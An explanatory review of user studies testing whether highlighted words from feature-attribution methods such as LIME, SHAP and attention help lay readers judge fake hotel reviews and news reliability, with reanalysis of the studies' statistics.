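# Do highlighted words help lay readers judge reliability? Findings from user studies of feature-attribution explanations

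## What is a token-level rationale, and what would count as helping a reader?

A token-level rationale is a display that marks the words of a text that most influenced a machine-learning model's output. (A token is the unit of text that a model processes, usually a word or part of one.) Researchers also call the marked words highlights. Typically, a person reads a news article, headline or hotel review on a screen. A classifier, a program that sorts texts into categories, has already rated the text, for example as "fake" or "17% reliable". The screen shades or colours the words that most influenced the rating, and the person then decides how far to believe the text.

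Highlights might help by drawing a reader's attention to suspicious wording, or by exposing a verdict that rests on poor grounds, so that the reader overrules it. Since 2019, several experiments have tested whether lay readers, meaning people with no professional training in fact-checking, journalism or machine learning, judge texts more accurately with highlights. Most used small classifiers, far weaker than the language models of 2026. Highlights are still in use. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, treats them as one of three main ways to explain a language model's output, along with free-text explanations (reasons written in sentences) and step-by-step reasoning traces.

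### How a word gets its score

Feature attribution is the general name for methods that give each input feature, such as a word, a score for its influence on one prediction. The easiest case is a linear classifier. It holds a fixed weight for every word it knows, adds up the weights of the words in the text, and adds a constant:

score = constant + weight of word 1 + weight of word 2 + … + weight of the last word

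As an example, an invented classifier scores the invented headline "Senate report reveals shocking cure for flu". Positive weights count towards "fake", negative weights count towards "real", and the constant is −0.3.

| Senate | report | reveals | shocking | cure | for | flu |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.6 | −0.8 | +0.5 | +1.4 | +0.9 | 0.0 | −0.1 |

The weights sum to 1.3, and the constant brings the score to 1.0, which is above zero, so the verdict is "fake". To display a probability, a system can pass the score through the logistic function, 1/(1 + e^−score), which turns 1.0 into about 73%. The score depends only on the word weights and the constant. Removing "shocking" lowers it to −0.4 and changes the verdict to "real", while removing "report" raises it to 1.8 and makes the headline look more fake. *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models*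 (Lai and Tan, 2018) used a linear classifier like this, a support vector machine that ignores word order, to distinguish genuine hotel reviews from deceptive ones.

Most models offer no such list of weights. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) proposed LIME, which estimates them by deleting random sets of words from a text, running the classifier on each shortened version, and fitting a linear model to the results. Versions closer to the original count for more in the fit, and a cap on the number of words keeps the explanation short. The fitted weights are the word scores for that text alone. In one demonstration, a classifier that distinguished posts about Christianity from posts about atheism with 94% accuracy relied on "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which were left over from message headers. LIME's scores are somewhat uncertain because they depend on a random sample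 of deletions, a problem that *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) examines.

SHAP deals with words whose effects depend on each other. Lundberg and Lee (2017) showed in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* that LIME and several rival methods all produce the same kind of explanation, a constant plus a sum of word effects. They set the size of each effect using the Shapley value from game theory, which is the average change in the output when a word is added, taken over every possible order of adding the words one at a time. For example, a model's output might be 0 with neither "miracle" nor "cure", 0.2 with "miracle" alone, 0.1 with "cure" alone, and 0.9 with both. "Miracle" adds 0.2 if it enters first and 0.8 if it enters second, so its SHAP value is 0.5. The value for "cure" is 0.4, and the two sum to 0.9. For a linear classifier whose words occur independently,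 a word's SHAP value is its weight times the difference between its value in this text and its average value in the data. If "report" occurs once in every tenth headline, its SHAP value in the example is −0.8 × (1 − 0.1) = −0.72. A model rarely has a natural way to run with a word "absent", so anyone using SHAP has to choose one. *The many Shapley values for model explanation* (2019) shows that different choices lead to different Shapley values for the same prediction.

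For each text, many neural networks compute attention weights, which are non-negative, sum to one, and govern how much each word contributes to the next stage of processing. A designer can shade the words by these weights with almost no extra work, as Mohseni, Yang and colleagues (2020) did for news headlines in *Machine Learning Explanations to Prevent Overtrust in Fake News Detection*. Researchers dispute whether the shading explains anything. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) shuffled the weights at random and found that the output often hardly changed, though results were better for simpler networks. Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) replied in *Attention is not not Explanation* that the conclusion depends on how explanation is defined, and that the earlier tests had not shown attention to be useless as an explanation.

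A random forest is a collection of decision trees, each of which classifies a text through a series of yes-or-no tests on its features. The usual importance score, mean decrease in impurity, measures how much the tests on a feature separate the classes in the training data, averaged over all the trees. In *From global to local MDI variable importances for random forests*, Sutera, Louppe and colleagues (2021) stress that this measure is global, meaning that it ranks features for a whole dataset rather than for a particular text. They derive a separate local version based on the tests that a single text goes through in each tree.

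That distinction affects one of the main reader studies, *Rating Reliability and Bias in News Articles* (Horne, Nevo and colleagues, 2019). Horne and colleagues used mean decrease in impurity to pick the top four features for each verdict, then highlighted four to eight examples of them in the article. The features were properties such as emotional tone and subjectivity, not individual words. They describe the feature ranking as specific to each article, but the standard formula gives every article the same ranking. The highlights may therefore have marked features the model relies on in general, rather than those that drove its score for that article.

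Any method that scores words one at a time also misses the effects of words in combination. Sun gives the example of a fact-checking model that relies on a match between a name in the claim and the same name in the evidence. A score for either word alone does not show that match. Some methods score pairs of words or phrases, but experiments on news and reviews have mostly shown readers single-word highlights.

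### Signed and unsigned highlights

Ignoring sign, the three largest weights in the invented headline belong to "shocking", "cure" and "report". An unsigned display shades words only by how much they mattered, so "report" is nearly as dark as "cure". A reader could easily conclude that "report" counted against the headline, when it counted in its favour. A signed display avoids this by using colour to show which label each word supports. Ribeiro and colleagues printed words that pointed to Christianity in green and those that pointed to atheism in magenta.

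Unsigned highlights are sometimes a deliberate choice. Lai and Tan shaded the ten words with the largest absolute weights in each review but hid the signs, because they wanted to test highlights without revealing the model's verdict, which readers could guess from mostly "deceptive" colours. Attention weights have no sign to show. Liu, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Attention-Model Explainability through Faithfulness Violation Test*, checked how much the missing sign matters by replacing the input that an explanation ranked highest and measuring the model's confidence. If confidence rises, that input had been counting against the prediction. Of the nine methods they tried, on text and images, raw attention did worst.

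Explanation methods differ in both the scores they give words and how they display them, so comparing two real systems cannot show which difference influenced readers. Lim and Perrault (2023), in *XAI in Automated Fact-Checking?*, avoided this problem by using mock-ups that displayed the same word scores in the styles of LIME, SHAP and attention. The LIME and SHAP styles distinguished positive from negative scores, while the attention style used a single shade.

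### Faithful or merely plausible

Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects what drove the model's prediction. Plausibility is how convincing the explanation looks to people. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) argued that researchers kept confusing the two and should measure them separately.

A linear classifier's weights are faithful by construction. For other models, nobody can directly observe the reasons for a prediction, so researchers test highlights by deleting words. Sun describes the two standard tests. Comprehensiveness is whether the model loses confidence when the highlighted words are removed, and sufficiency is whether the highlighted words alone preserve the prediction. Both tests use incomplete texts unlike those the model was trained on, so Sun treats them as partial diagnostics.

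Highlights can seem sensible to people but be a poor guide to which words influenced the model. In *Fine-grained Sentiment Analysis with Faithful Attention* (2019), crowd workers judged one model's attention highlights sensible 93.3% of the time. Yet using those highlights to find the word that most influenced the model took about 17 probes on average, more than a random baseline needed.

A gain for readers also doesn't prove that an explanation is faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would learn to distrust verdicts that came with highlighted punctuation, and they would make better decisions, even though the highlights didn't reflect how the model worked. Conversely, a perfectly faithful highlight on "Posting" doesn't help a reader judge whether a post concerns atheism,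 even if it is a good reason to doubt the classifier. Usefulness to a reader is therefore a third quality, which Sun calls utility, and only an experiment with readers can measure it.

### Four conditions and what they compare

An experimenter can show participants the text alone (the unaided condition), with highlights only, with the model's verdict only (the verdict-only condition), or with both. The effect a study measures depends on which two conditions it compares.

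| Comparison | Question |
|---|---|
| Highlights only against unaided | Do marked words help people who must reach their own conclusion? |
| Verdict only against unaided | Does the model's answer help? |
| Verdict plus highlights against unaided | Does the whole package help? |
| Verdict plus highlights against verdict only | Do highlights add anything to the model's answer? |

The third and fourth rows are easy to confuse. Suppose readers get 55% of headlines right unaided, 70% with the verdict, and 71% with the verdict and highlights. It would be true that "explained AI assistance" raised accuracy by 16 points, but the verdict alone accounts for 15 of them. Adding highlights to a system that already displays a verdict would raise accuracy by only one point.

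Lai and Tan ran all four conditions in one experiment. Neither Horne and colleagues nor Mohseni and colleagues had a highlights-only group. The control group in Lim and Perrault's study saw the verdict, so the study measures what a display adds to a verdict but cannot show whether the verdict itself was useful. The last comparison in the table isolates the effect of highlights only if nothing else on the screen changes. Horne and colleagues' explanation screen also listed the most important features, and one of Mohseni and colleagues' screens combined the word heatmap with charts for related articles and their sources, so any difference those screens made can't be attributed to highlights alone.

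### What to measure

Accuracy is the share of texts that a reader labels correctly. *Designing Effective AI Explanations for Misinformation Detection* (2025) reports both plain accuracy and accuracy weighted by the reader's confidence, separately from how useful people found the explanation. Other studies ask readers for a rating. Horne and colleagues used a scale from 1 (completely unreliable) to 10 (completely reliable) and counted a lower rating for an unreliable article as an improvement. Ratings pick up small shifts that a yes-or-no answer would miss, but a reader who lowers an unreliable article's rating from 9 to 7 still believes it.

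The follow rate is the share of cases in which a reader's answer matches the model's verdict. Lai and Tan call it "trust", while Mohseni and colleagues call it an agreement rate and use it to measure reliance. Lim and Perrault also report "agreement" with the fact-checker, but they scored answers against each story's true label, so their measure is closer to graded accuracy. A higher follow rate raises readers' accuracy where the model is right and lowers it where the model is wrong. Following a wrong verdict is called overreliance.

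Studies have also measured which stories readers would share and what they learn about the model. Lim and Perrault asked people whether they would consider sharing each story on social media. Mohseni and colleagues had participants pick 12 stories to share from a mixed queue and calculated the fraction that were true. The researchers also interrupted the last four stories to ask participants what the detector would predict, which tested whether they had worked out how it behaved.

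These outcomes don't always occur together. A reader who notices that the classifier tends to rate headlines containing "shocking" as unreliable can predict its next output without knowing whether the headline is true. Someone may also recognise a story as false and share it anyway, as a joke or to please friends.

Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading*, found such a split in experiments on judging the fat content of meals from photographs, with a simulated AI that was right 75% of the time. One explanation showed similar plates of food, and the other listed the ingredients the AI had recognised. People who had to guess the AI's answer preferred and trusted the similar plates. Those who made the decision themselves preferred and trusted the ingredient lists, yet they caught more of the AI's errors with the similar plates. Buçinca and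 colleagues had expected this mismatch because a guessing task forces people to study the explanation, whereas people making a decision can ignore it. The experiments used meals rather than news, but someone reading an article can also ignore the highlights.

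## Can highlighted words teach people to spot deceptive text?

The experiments that most clearly separate the effect of highlights from the effect of the model's verdict ask people to spot fake hotel reviews. Most use a collection that Myle Ott and colleagues built between 2011 and 2013. It contains 800 genuine reviews of 20 Chicago hotels from the travel site TripAdvisor and 800 deceptive ones by crowdworkers (people paid to do small tasks online) who made up their stays.

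Judging news differs from judging hotel reviews because a reader who doubts a headline can look up the event or check the outlet, and may already know something about the subject. A reader of a hotel review has only the wording, and no search will show whether the writer stayed at the hotel. Lai and Tan add that fake news can be hard to define and doesn't always fall into two classes. Wording isn't a perfect guide to reviews, since a deceptive writer could copy a genuine review word for word.

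In this collection, though, a review's wording is a strong clue to whether it is deceptive, and people miss it. Lai and Tan's linear classifier labelled 87% of unseen reviews correctly, while their unaided readers managed 51.1%, about the same as guessing. That leaves plenty of room for highlights to improve readers' accuracy. Any improvement might not carry over to news, where readers can judge by more than wording.

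### Highlights with and without the verdict

Lai and Tan recruited 80 American crowdworkers for each of nine conditions. Participants practised on three reviews with answers, then judged 20 more as genuine or deceptive, earning a bonus for each correct answer. Two conditions showed unsigned highlights without the model's prediction. One used a single colour, and the other used a heatmap, with darker blue for words the model weighted more heavily.

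| What readers saw with the review | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 51.1% |
| Unsigned highlights or heatmap | slightly higher |
| Verdict | 61.9% |
| Verdict and two similar reviews, one genuine and one deceptive | 69.7% |
| Verdict and heatmap | 72.5% |
| Verdict and a statement that the model is about 87% accurate | 74.6% |

Both kinds of highlights gave a small but statistically significant gain over unaided reading, meaning one that chance alone would seldom produce. The verdict alone added 10.8 points, significantly more than the heatmap alone. Lai and Tan suspect that highlights might not have helped at all without the practice reviews. One of these was a deceptive review with many highlighted uses of "my", and a participant described looking for reviews with the most "my" and "I".

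Adding the heatmap to the verdict raised people's accuracy by 10.6 points. A single sentence about the model's accuracy, with no information about the review itself, did at least as well. The heatmap may have worked in the same way, by making people readier to accept the verdict.

### Highlights on random words

To test for this, Lai and Tan showed another group the verdict with a heatmap that highlighted the same number of words, chosen at random. These readers followed the verdict in 73.4% of cases, compared with 78.7% for readers who saw the real heatmap. Both rates were significantly higher than with the verdict alone, so highlights made people more likely to follow the verdict even when they contained no information about the model's reasons. The 5.3-point difference between the two heatmaps was also statistically significant and must come from which words were highlighted.

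For this comparison, Lai and Tan report how often participants followed the model's verdict. In *Explanations are a Means to an End*, Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025) reanalysed the same data to measure participants' accuracy. The figures are gains in accuracy over seeing the verdict alone, and the range shows the statistical uncertainty.

| Added to the verdict | Gain in accuracy | 95% confidence interval |
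|---|---|---|
| Real heatmap | 10 points | 7 to 13 |
| Two similar reviews | 8 points | 4 to 11 |
| Random heatmap | 7 points | 3 to 10 |

Random highlights produced about 70% of the gain that real highlights did. Following the verdict more often helped because the model was right far more often than the readers were. The intervals for the real and random heatmaps overlap, so the size of the three-point difference between them is uncertain.

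Guo and colleagues also prove a general result that helps to interpret these numbers. Let R be the highest accuracy an ideal reader could reach with certain information, knowing exactly how wording and deception go together. Then:

R(text, verdict, highlights) = R(text, verdict)

The two sides are equal because a program computes the highlights from the text and the verdict, so they add no new information. Highlights can help real readers only because real readers fall short of the ideal. They might draw attention to telling words that a reader would have missed, or make the reader more willing to accept the verdict. Random highlights can't systematically point to telling words, so most of their effect probably came from making readers more willing to accept the verdict.

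Another part of Lai and Tan's study supports this reading. They told some participants, falsely, that the model was 70%, 60% or 50% accurate, while keeping its verdicts the same. When two answers are equally common, a model that is right half the time is no better than guessing. Yet people who read the 50% statement still did significantly better than people who saw the verdict with no statement. The advantage disappeared when the message added that the model was correct "5 out of 10 times". Many readers apparently responded to the presence of a supporting detail without working out what it implied.

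Readers followed correct verdicts more often than wrong ones in all five main conditions that included a verdict, but the difference wasn't statistically significant with the real heatmap. Only about 13% of the verdicts were wrong, so the study had limited data on how readers responded to wrong ones. *Dissenting Explanations* (2023) used the same task to test explanations that supported the opposite verdict and found that they reduced overreliance without making people less accurate.

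Lai and Tan found no group of readers that clearly gained more than others. Accuracy showed no consistent trend with age or education, and women were slightly more accurate than men, but never significantly so. People who called the hints useful were significantly more accurate in three conditions, but one of those was the random heatmap. Calling the highlights useful is therefore poor evidence that a reader learned from them.

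### Teaching readers before the test

Three practice reviews are not much of a lesson. Lai, Liu and Tan (2020), in *Why is 'Chicago' deceptive?*, tested whether a proper tutorial would help people learn the patterns well enough to use them unaided. They assigned 480 crowdworkers to six groups:

- One group had no training.
- One read six rules from earlier research. For example, deceptive reviews dwell on things outside the hotel, such as a husband or a business trip, while genuine ones give concrete details such as "small" or "bathroom".
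- Three groups worked through ten example reviews. They guessed each label, then saw the right answer, the model's verdict and signed highlights. The groups differed only in how the researchers chose the examples: at random, to cover as many important words as possible, or so that important words came up again after a gap.
- The last group received the rules along with examples that repeated important words.

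Everyone then judged 20 new reviews without help. The trained groups judged about 60% correctly. All did slightly better than the untrained group, but only two tutorials, the rules and the random examples, gave a statistically significant improvement. The group a person was in accounted for only about 3% of the variation in accuracy. No tutorial was significantly better than another, so carefully selecting the examples had no detectable benefit.

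Participants rated the tutorials more highly than these results justify. About 74% of those who received a tutorial called it useful, and the share rose to 90% among those whose tutorial combined rules and examples. However, the combined tutorial's advantage over no training was not statistically significant.

This experiment shows that a short lesson helps a little, but it is unclear how much the highlights contributed. The example groups also learned the correct answers, and no group saw the same examples without highlights. The rules worked about as well, and they required no highlights in the tutorial or the test reviews.

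### Adding the sign

In a second experiment, Lai and colleagues gave another 480 people the combined tutorial, and this time let most of them keep some help during the test. People without help again got about 60% right. Unsigned highlights made no detectable difference (p = 0.67). Signed highlights, with green for genuine and red for deceptive, raised accuracy to about 70%, significantly higher than with no help or unsigned highlights.

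Three other groups saw signed highlights and the verdict. One of these groups also saw the rules, and another saw the rules and a statement of the model's accuracy. None of the three did significantly better than the group that saw only signed highlights. Every group that saw a verdict also saw signed highlights, so the experiment can't show what the highlights would add to a verdict.

The result for unsigned highlights may be compatible with the small gain in Lai and Tan's study because the two studies had different baselines. Lai and Tan compared highlights with guessing by people who had almost no training, whereas everyone in this study had already completed a longer tutorial and may have picked up the most obvious cues, such as "my" and "I". With 80 people judging 20 reviews each, this study could also easily have missed a true difference of three or four points.

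### A pattern or the verdict?

The sign made a large difference, and one of the tutorial reviews shows why. It begins "You made Chicago a wonderful stay!" and goes on to praise a gorgeous room where the guest didn't even have to ask for anything. The review is deceptive, and the model labelled it correctly. The signed display coloured these ten words:

| Colour | Words |
|---|---|
| Red (deceptive) | ask, back, be, Chicago, I, my, will |
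| Green (genuine) | on, that, very |

Hardly any of these words would seem suspicious to someone who didn't know the model, but readers can get the right answer without understanding them. Seven words are red and three are green, so a reader who goes with the more common colour will choose "deceptive". Counting repeats widens the margin to ten red and four green, because "I" appears four times and "very" twice.

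This shortcut works because a linear classifier makes its prediction by adding up word weights, and signed highlights show the ten largest. A reader who weighs red against green is roughly repeating that sum without the smaller weights. Many small weights can outweigh a few large ones, but the colours usually give a good idea of the prediction. In the unsigned version of the same review, all ten words are blue, so the reader has to know whether "will" and "on" count for or against deception.

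Two results from the second experiment make it less likely that signed highlights helped by teaching people a pattern that they then applied with their own judgement. First, accuracy rose only when the colours showed whether a word pointed towards or away from deception. If the tutorial had taught readers which words point to deception, unsigned highlights should also have helped afterwards, because they mark the important words and readers could have worked out the direction themselves. Second, adding the verdict to signed highlights gave no significant improvement, as one would expect if readers had largely worked out the verdict already.

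Arora, Pruthi and colleagues (2021), in *Explain, Edit, and Understand*, removed highlights altogether from their test phase, partly because the highlights might leak the model's answer. Lai and Tan had earlier hidden the signs of the word weights because of the same concern.

Lai and colleagues interpret their results more favourably. They regard signed highlights as a fairly weak push towards the model's answer that leaves people more in charge of the decision than an explicit verdict does. Some evidence supports this view. Readers with signed highlights were about 70% accurate, while the model was 86.3% accurate, so they clearly didn't follow the colours every time. Of the 320 people who saw signed highlights, 26 beat the model on the 20 reviews they judged, compared with 2 of the 480 people in the first experiment.

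Neither point is conclusive. People who see an explicit verdict don't always follow it either. In Lai and Tan's study, their accuracy ranged from 61.9% to 74.6%. Of the 320 people in the second comparison, 240 saw the verdict as well as the highlights. Each person judged only 20 reviews, so someone who usually follows the model can also beat it by a lucky guess or two. A direct test would be to have readers guess the model's verdict from the colours alone. Without such a test, the most likely explanation is that signed highlights helped mainly by revealing the model's answer.

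### Highlights from a stronger model

The third experiment compared highlights from the linear model with highlights from BERT, a neural language model that Google released in 2018. BERT was the more accurate classifier, at 90.9%. Lai and colleagues took BERT's highlights from its attention weights, which have no sign, and from LIME, which gives signed scores. They tested each of the three kinds of highlights with and without a tutorial, on 480 people in all. No one saw an explicit verdict during the test.

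Readers did best with the linear model's highlights, next best with LIME's and worst with attention, even though the linear model was the less accurate classifier. All pairwise differences were statistically significant (p < 0.001). The kind of highlight accounted for about 13% of the variation in readers' accuracy, and the tutorial for about 5%. Training helped with all three kinds, but even then the best accuracy was only around 70%.

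Attention may have done poorly because its highlights were unsigned, and unsigned highlights had already failed in the second experiment. Missing signs can't explain the gap between LIME and the linear model, because both used signed colours. Lai and colleagues attribute that gap to the simpler model being easier to interpret. The colours may instead have revealed the linear model's verdict more reliably, since they show actual terms from the sum that produces it, while LIME only approximates BERT's behaviour near a given text. The experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

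A newer general-purpose model isn't necessarily a better source of help for this task. In *Why is "Chicago" Predictive of Deceptive Reviews?*, Qu, Guo and Wang (2025) asked GPT-5 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5, Amazon's Nova Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash to classify the same reviews without any training examples. Their accuracy ranged from 55% to 67%, and they caught only 19% to 48% of the deceptive reviews. A simple linear classifier trained on the collection did much better. None of the four was its developer's strongest model, and far more capable ones have appeared since.

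### Memorised words

Before running their large experiments, Lai and colleagues watched 16 people go through a tutorial and judge 20 reviews while thinking aloud. All were engineering graduate students, most in computer science, so if anything they should have found the highlights easier to interpret than lay readers would.

All twelve students who had seen examples with highlighted words were confused about why the model had picked those words, and they made up reasons to help themselves remember. Seven relied on memory or simple matching. "My husband is deceptive, I is deceptive, Chicago is deceptive," one recited. The same student could find no "rhyme or reason" for the labels. Another decided that nobody would bother to write a long fake review and began judging by length. A few did better and worked out on their own that deceptive reviews lack specific details.

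All eight students who had read the rules could recall and apply a couple of them, although some complained that there were too many to remember. Unlike a highlighted "will" or "on", a rule at least describes something about the writing that a reader can look for in a new text.

The word "Chicago" can signal a fake hotel review because someone imagining a stay tends to name the city, while a real guest is more likely to mention a particular street or the river. Readers who understand this can apply it to hotels anywhere. If they have only memorised "Chicago" as a sign of deception, they may misjudge a genuine review of a New York hotel that mentions Chicago as a comparison.

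Qu and colleagues trained a classifier on single words in the Chicago reviews and tested it on 480 reviews of hotels in Houston, New York and Los Angeles. Its F1 score, which combines the share of fakes it catches with the share of flagged reviews that are fake, was about 0.88 on Chicago reviews but 0.70 on the others. The local city name was among the strongest signs of deception in those cities too, so the general pattern held even though the word "Chicago" was no longer a useful cue. A person who learns individual words from highlights is likely to have the same trouble with new material.

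### Practice with the model

People may need to experiment with a model before its highlights make sense. Arora and colleagues let 173 crowdworkers do this in sessions of about 90 minutes. On each of 20 training reviews, participants guessed the model's prediction, then edited the review to make the model less confident. The prediction, confidence and highlights updated as they typed. Participants averaged more than seven edits per review. After every two training reviews, they completed a test review, where they could still see the model's response but no highlights.

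The highlights didn't help people predict the models' classifications. For a linear model, participants predicted 54.5% of classifications correctly if they had seen its word weights during training, and 53.1% if they had not. For BERT, the figures were 56.4% with LIME and 57.1% without highlights. No method made a significant difference. Participants were predicting the models' classifications, not judging whether reviews were genuine, but both models were nearly 90% accurate, so anyone who had learned to predict them would also have become good at spotting fakes.

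Participants concentrated their edits on highlighted words, making over 40% of them on the top fifth, so lack of attention doesn't explain the failure. But they learned little from the highlights. During training, people who saw the linear model's weights reduced its confidence by 21.3 points on average, against 8.0 for people without highlights. Once the highlights were removed, the reductions were 8.9 and 5.9 points. Arora and colleagues call this smaller gap significant, but the confidence interval in their regression runs from slightly below zero to 6 points. LIME gave no benefit on the test reviews.

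Lists of influential words helped people even after training. Arora and colleagues trained a linear model to imitate BERT and listed the 20 words that most strongly favoured each verdict. Participants who saw these lists along with highlights in training lowered BERT's confidence on test reviews by 23.6 points, compared with 9.2 for those given no explanation. They also reversed its verdict on 31.6% of those reviews, compared with 12.4% for the group without explanations. People can reuse a fixed list from one review to the next, whereas highlights change with every text. The lists taught people which words would sway the model, but did not make them better at predicting its overall verdict.

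### Adding the reason

If readers fail because they don't know why a word matters, telling them should help. Qu and colleagues used language models to generate possible explanations for why 30 words predicted genuine or deceptive reviews. The explanation for "Chicago", for example, was that deceptive reviews tend to use generic terms and prominent place or brand names. In a study with 220 crowdworkers, people who received such explanations later detected deception significantly better than people who had seen only the words. Both groups did this without a model's help or answers, so the result is more direct evidence of learning than higher accuracy with signed highlights on screen.

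Qu and colleagues then interviewed eight people who had judged reviews using the model's verdict and highlighted words, first without explanations and then with them. All eight found the highlighted words confusing without explanations, and they tended to invent reasons unrelated to the model. With explanations, they began to discuss writing habits instead of isolated words, and most rejected explanations that conflicted with their own experience. Everyone saw the explanations second, so some of the change could have come from practice. The explanations may also misdescribe the model, because they are a language model's guesses about why certain words predict deception. Qu and colleagues checked that the guesses fitted the data but don't claim that every one is faithful.

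Naveed, Shajalal and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations*, argue that highlights suit this task badly because genuine and fake reviews use much the same vocabulary, so the highlighted words often reflect statistical patterns that mean nothing to a reader. The ten people they interviewed judged reviews by qualities that a single word can't show, such as coherence, believable emotion and the detail of the experience. Another 166 participants rated written explanations against highlights for qualities such as clarity and trust. Those ratings measure how people felt about the explanations, and the tutorial experiments suggest that people can find a lesson very useful while learning little from it.

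## Do highlights improve ratings of news articles, and for which readers?

News readers, unlike people judging hotel reviews, often hold opinions about the subject that may lead them to ignore a machine's advice. In 2019, Horne and colleagues tested an AI assistant on news articles with 654 crowdworkers. They concluded that the assistant improved people's ratings when it explained its verdicts, and that some kinds of reader benefited more than others. Their data show a clear gain from explanations on unreliable articles, but little evidence that the gain differed between readers.

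### The 2019 experiment

Horne and colleagues took political articles from a large 2017 collection. The articles came from mainstream outlets such as the Associated Press and NPR, outlets that had published fabricated stories, such as Infowars and Natural News, and hyper-partisan sites such as Breitbart and Daily Kos. Five raters read each article against a checklist, and the researchers kept only those on which all five agreed. This left 13 unreliable, 11 reliable, 16 biased and 9 unbiased articles. Reliability meant how factual the reporting was, and bias meant one-sidedness or opinion.

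Each participant read three to five articles without the name of the outlet or the journalist, then rated them from 1 to 10 for reliability and for bias. There were three groups:

- 217 people saw only the text.
- 211 people also saw a sentence in bold red type giving the chance, according to "our smart AI system", that the article was reliable or biased.
- 226 people saw that sentence and the explanation, which named four important features, such as subjectivity, and highlighted examples of them in the article.

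Two random forests produced the verdicts, one for reliability and one for bias. The screen named the features, so readers knew what each highlighted phrase was supposed to illustrate, information that a plain word heatmap doesn't give.

### What the explanation added to the verdict

The table gives the average ratings. The first two rows are ratings of reliability, and the last two are ratings of bias.

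| Articles | Better rating | Text only | Verdict | Verdict and explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unreliable | Lower | 5.01 | 4.79 | 3.84 |
| Reliable | Higher | 6.64 | 7.34 | 7.10 |
| Biased | Higher | 6.58 | 6.97 | 7.15 |
| Unbiased | Lower | 4.37 | 4.42 | 3.89 |

On unreliable articles, the verdict alone barely changed the average rating. Adding the explanation lowered it by a further 0.95 points. This change was statistically significant, and it is the experiment's best evidence that an explanation can improve ratings more than a verdict alone. On reliable articles, the verdict alone raised the average rating by 0.70 points. People who also saw the explanation gave slightly lower ratings, but the difference was not significant.

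For biased articles, the results don't show that the explanation added anything to the verdict. Ratings from the group with the explanation were not significantly different from those of people who saw the verdict alone. Horne and colleagues still conclude that readers need explanations, because only the group with the explanation rated these articles significantly higher than the text-only group did. For unbiased articles, the test for any difference between the three groups narrowly missed significance (p = 0.051).

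The published averages and standard deviations allow a rough estimate of how much the explanation improved on the verdict. A positive estimate means that ratings moved in the right direction.

| Articles | Improvement over verdict alone | Approximate 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Unreliable | 0.95 | 0.50 to 1.40 |
| Unbiased | 0.53 | 0.07 to 0.99 |
| Biased | 0.18 | −0.22 to 0.58 |
| Reliable | −0.24 | −0.60 to 0.12 |

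If these intervals were corrected for multiple comparisons, the one for unbiased articles would include zero, but the one for unreliable articles would not. The gain on unreliable articles is about 0.4 standard deviations, so the two groups' ratings still overlapped a great deal.

Readers became better at telling reliable articles from unreliable ones when an explanation accompanied the verdict. The gap between the average reliability ratings of the two kinds of article was 1.63 points with text only, 2.55 with the verdict, and 3.26 with the verdict and explanation. The corresponding gap between biased and unbiased articles was 2.21, 2.55 and 3.26, so the explanation added 0.71 points in both cases. Average reliability ratings were lower with the explanation for both reliable and unreliable articles, but general suspicion would have lowered both by the same amount and left the gap unchanged.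 The same people rated both kinds of article, so the published figures don't allow an exact significance test for the gap.

Readers who saw the explanation still gave less extreme ratings than the assistant. The assistant gave unreliable articles an average 17% chance of being reliable, or about 2.5 on a scale from 1 to 10, while readers rated them 3.84. It gave reliable articles an 86% chance, or about 8.8, while readers rated them 7.10.

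Horne and colleagues suggest that explanations may help more with some articles than with others because a display can highlight an emotional or subjective phrase, but no phrase is an obvious example of being unbiased. The same reasoning could apply to reliable articles, where the explanation did not help.

### Scoring worse and benefiting less

Horne and colleagues asked participants six questions about their news habits and attitudes, such as how often they shared news on social media, and one about their political leaning. They write in their abstract that the assistant helps some consumers more than others. As evidence, they say that people who often read and share news on social media are worse at recognising unreliable and biased articles, while frequent news readers and people familiar with politics do much better.

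That evidence concerns the baseline gap, which is the difference in how well two groups rate articles in the same condition. It doesn't show how much the assistant helped each group. A difference in benefit would mean that one group improves more than the other when both get the same help.

The ratings of frequent sharers show why the distinction matters. All the assisted ratings in this table come from people who saw the explanation.

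| Readers | Articles | Text only | Assisted | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Often share news | Unreliable | 6.25 | 4.25 | 2.00 |
| Never share news | Unreliable | 4.50 | 3.75 | 0.75 |
| Trust news from social contacts | Unreliable | 5.25 | 4.00 | 1.25 |
| Don't trust news from social contacts | Unreliable | 4.50 | 3.50 | 1.00 |
| Very familiar with politics | Biased | 6.75 | 7.25 | 0.50 |
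| Not at all familiar with politics | Biased | 5.75 | 6.50 | 0.75 |

Frequent sharers gave unreliable articles higher ratings than people who never share, both with and without help. Yet their ratings also improved more:

(6.25 − 4.25) − (4.50 − 3.75) = 2.00 − 0.75 = 1.25

On these averages, frequent sharers were the worst at recognising unreliable articles and benefited most. The readers least familiar with politics also did worse on biased articles and improved slightly more.

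The extra 1.25 points may not reflect a real difference in benefit. The figure combines four averages, each with random error, and the error is largest for small groups. Horne and colleagues don't report how many people often shared news. If each condition had 20 frequent sharers and 80 people who never shared, and ratings varied about as much as in the whole sample, the margin of error on the difference in benefit would be about 1.6 points either way. A difference of 1.25 could then easily be chance.

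The appropriate way to check whether the assistant's effect depends on the kind of reader is an interaction test. Horne and colleagues ran 28 of these tests, one for each pairing of the six questions with the four article types and four more for political leaning. They found no significant interaction for any article type with sharing frequency, political familiarity, reading frequency, main source of news, trust in social contacts or political leaning.

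Only two of the 28 tests were significant, both for trust in mainstream media, one with reliable articles and one with unreliable articles. With the usual 5% threshold, 28 tests would produce 1.4 significant results on average even if every group benefited equally. If the tests were independent, two or more would be significant about 41% of the time. They aren't fully independent, since the same people appear in all of them, but two significant results out of 28 are still weak evidence that some groups benefited more than others. Horne and colleagues plot both interactions but don't discuss which readers benefited more or why. Each test also covers all three conditions together, so we can't tell from a significant result whether people responded differently to the verdict or to the explanation.

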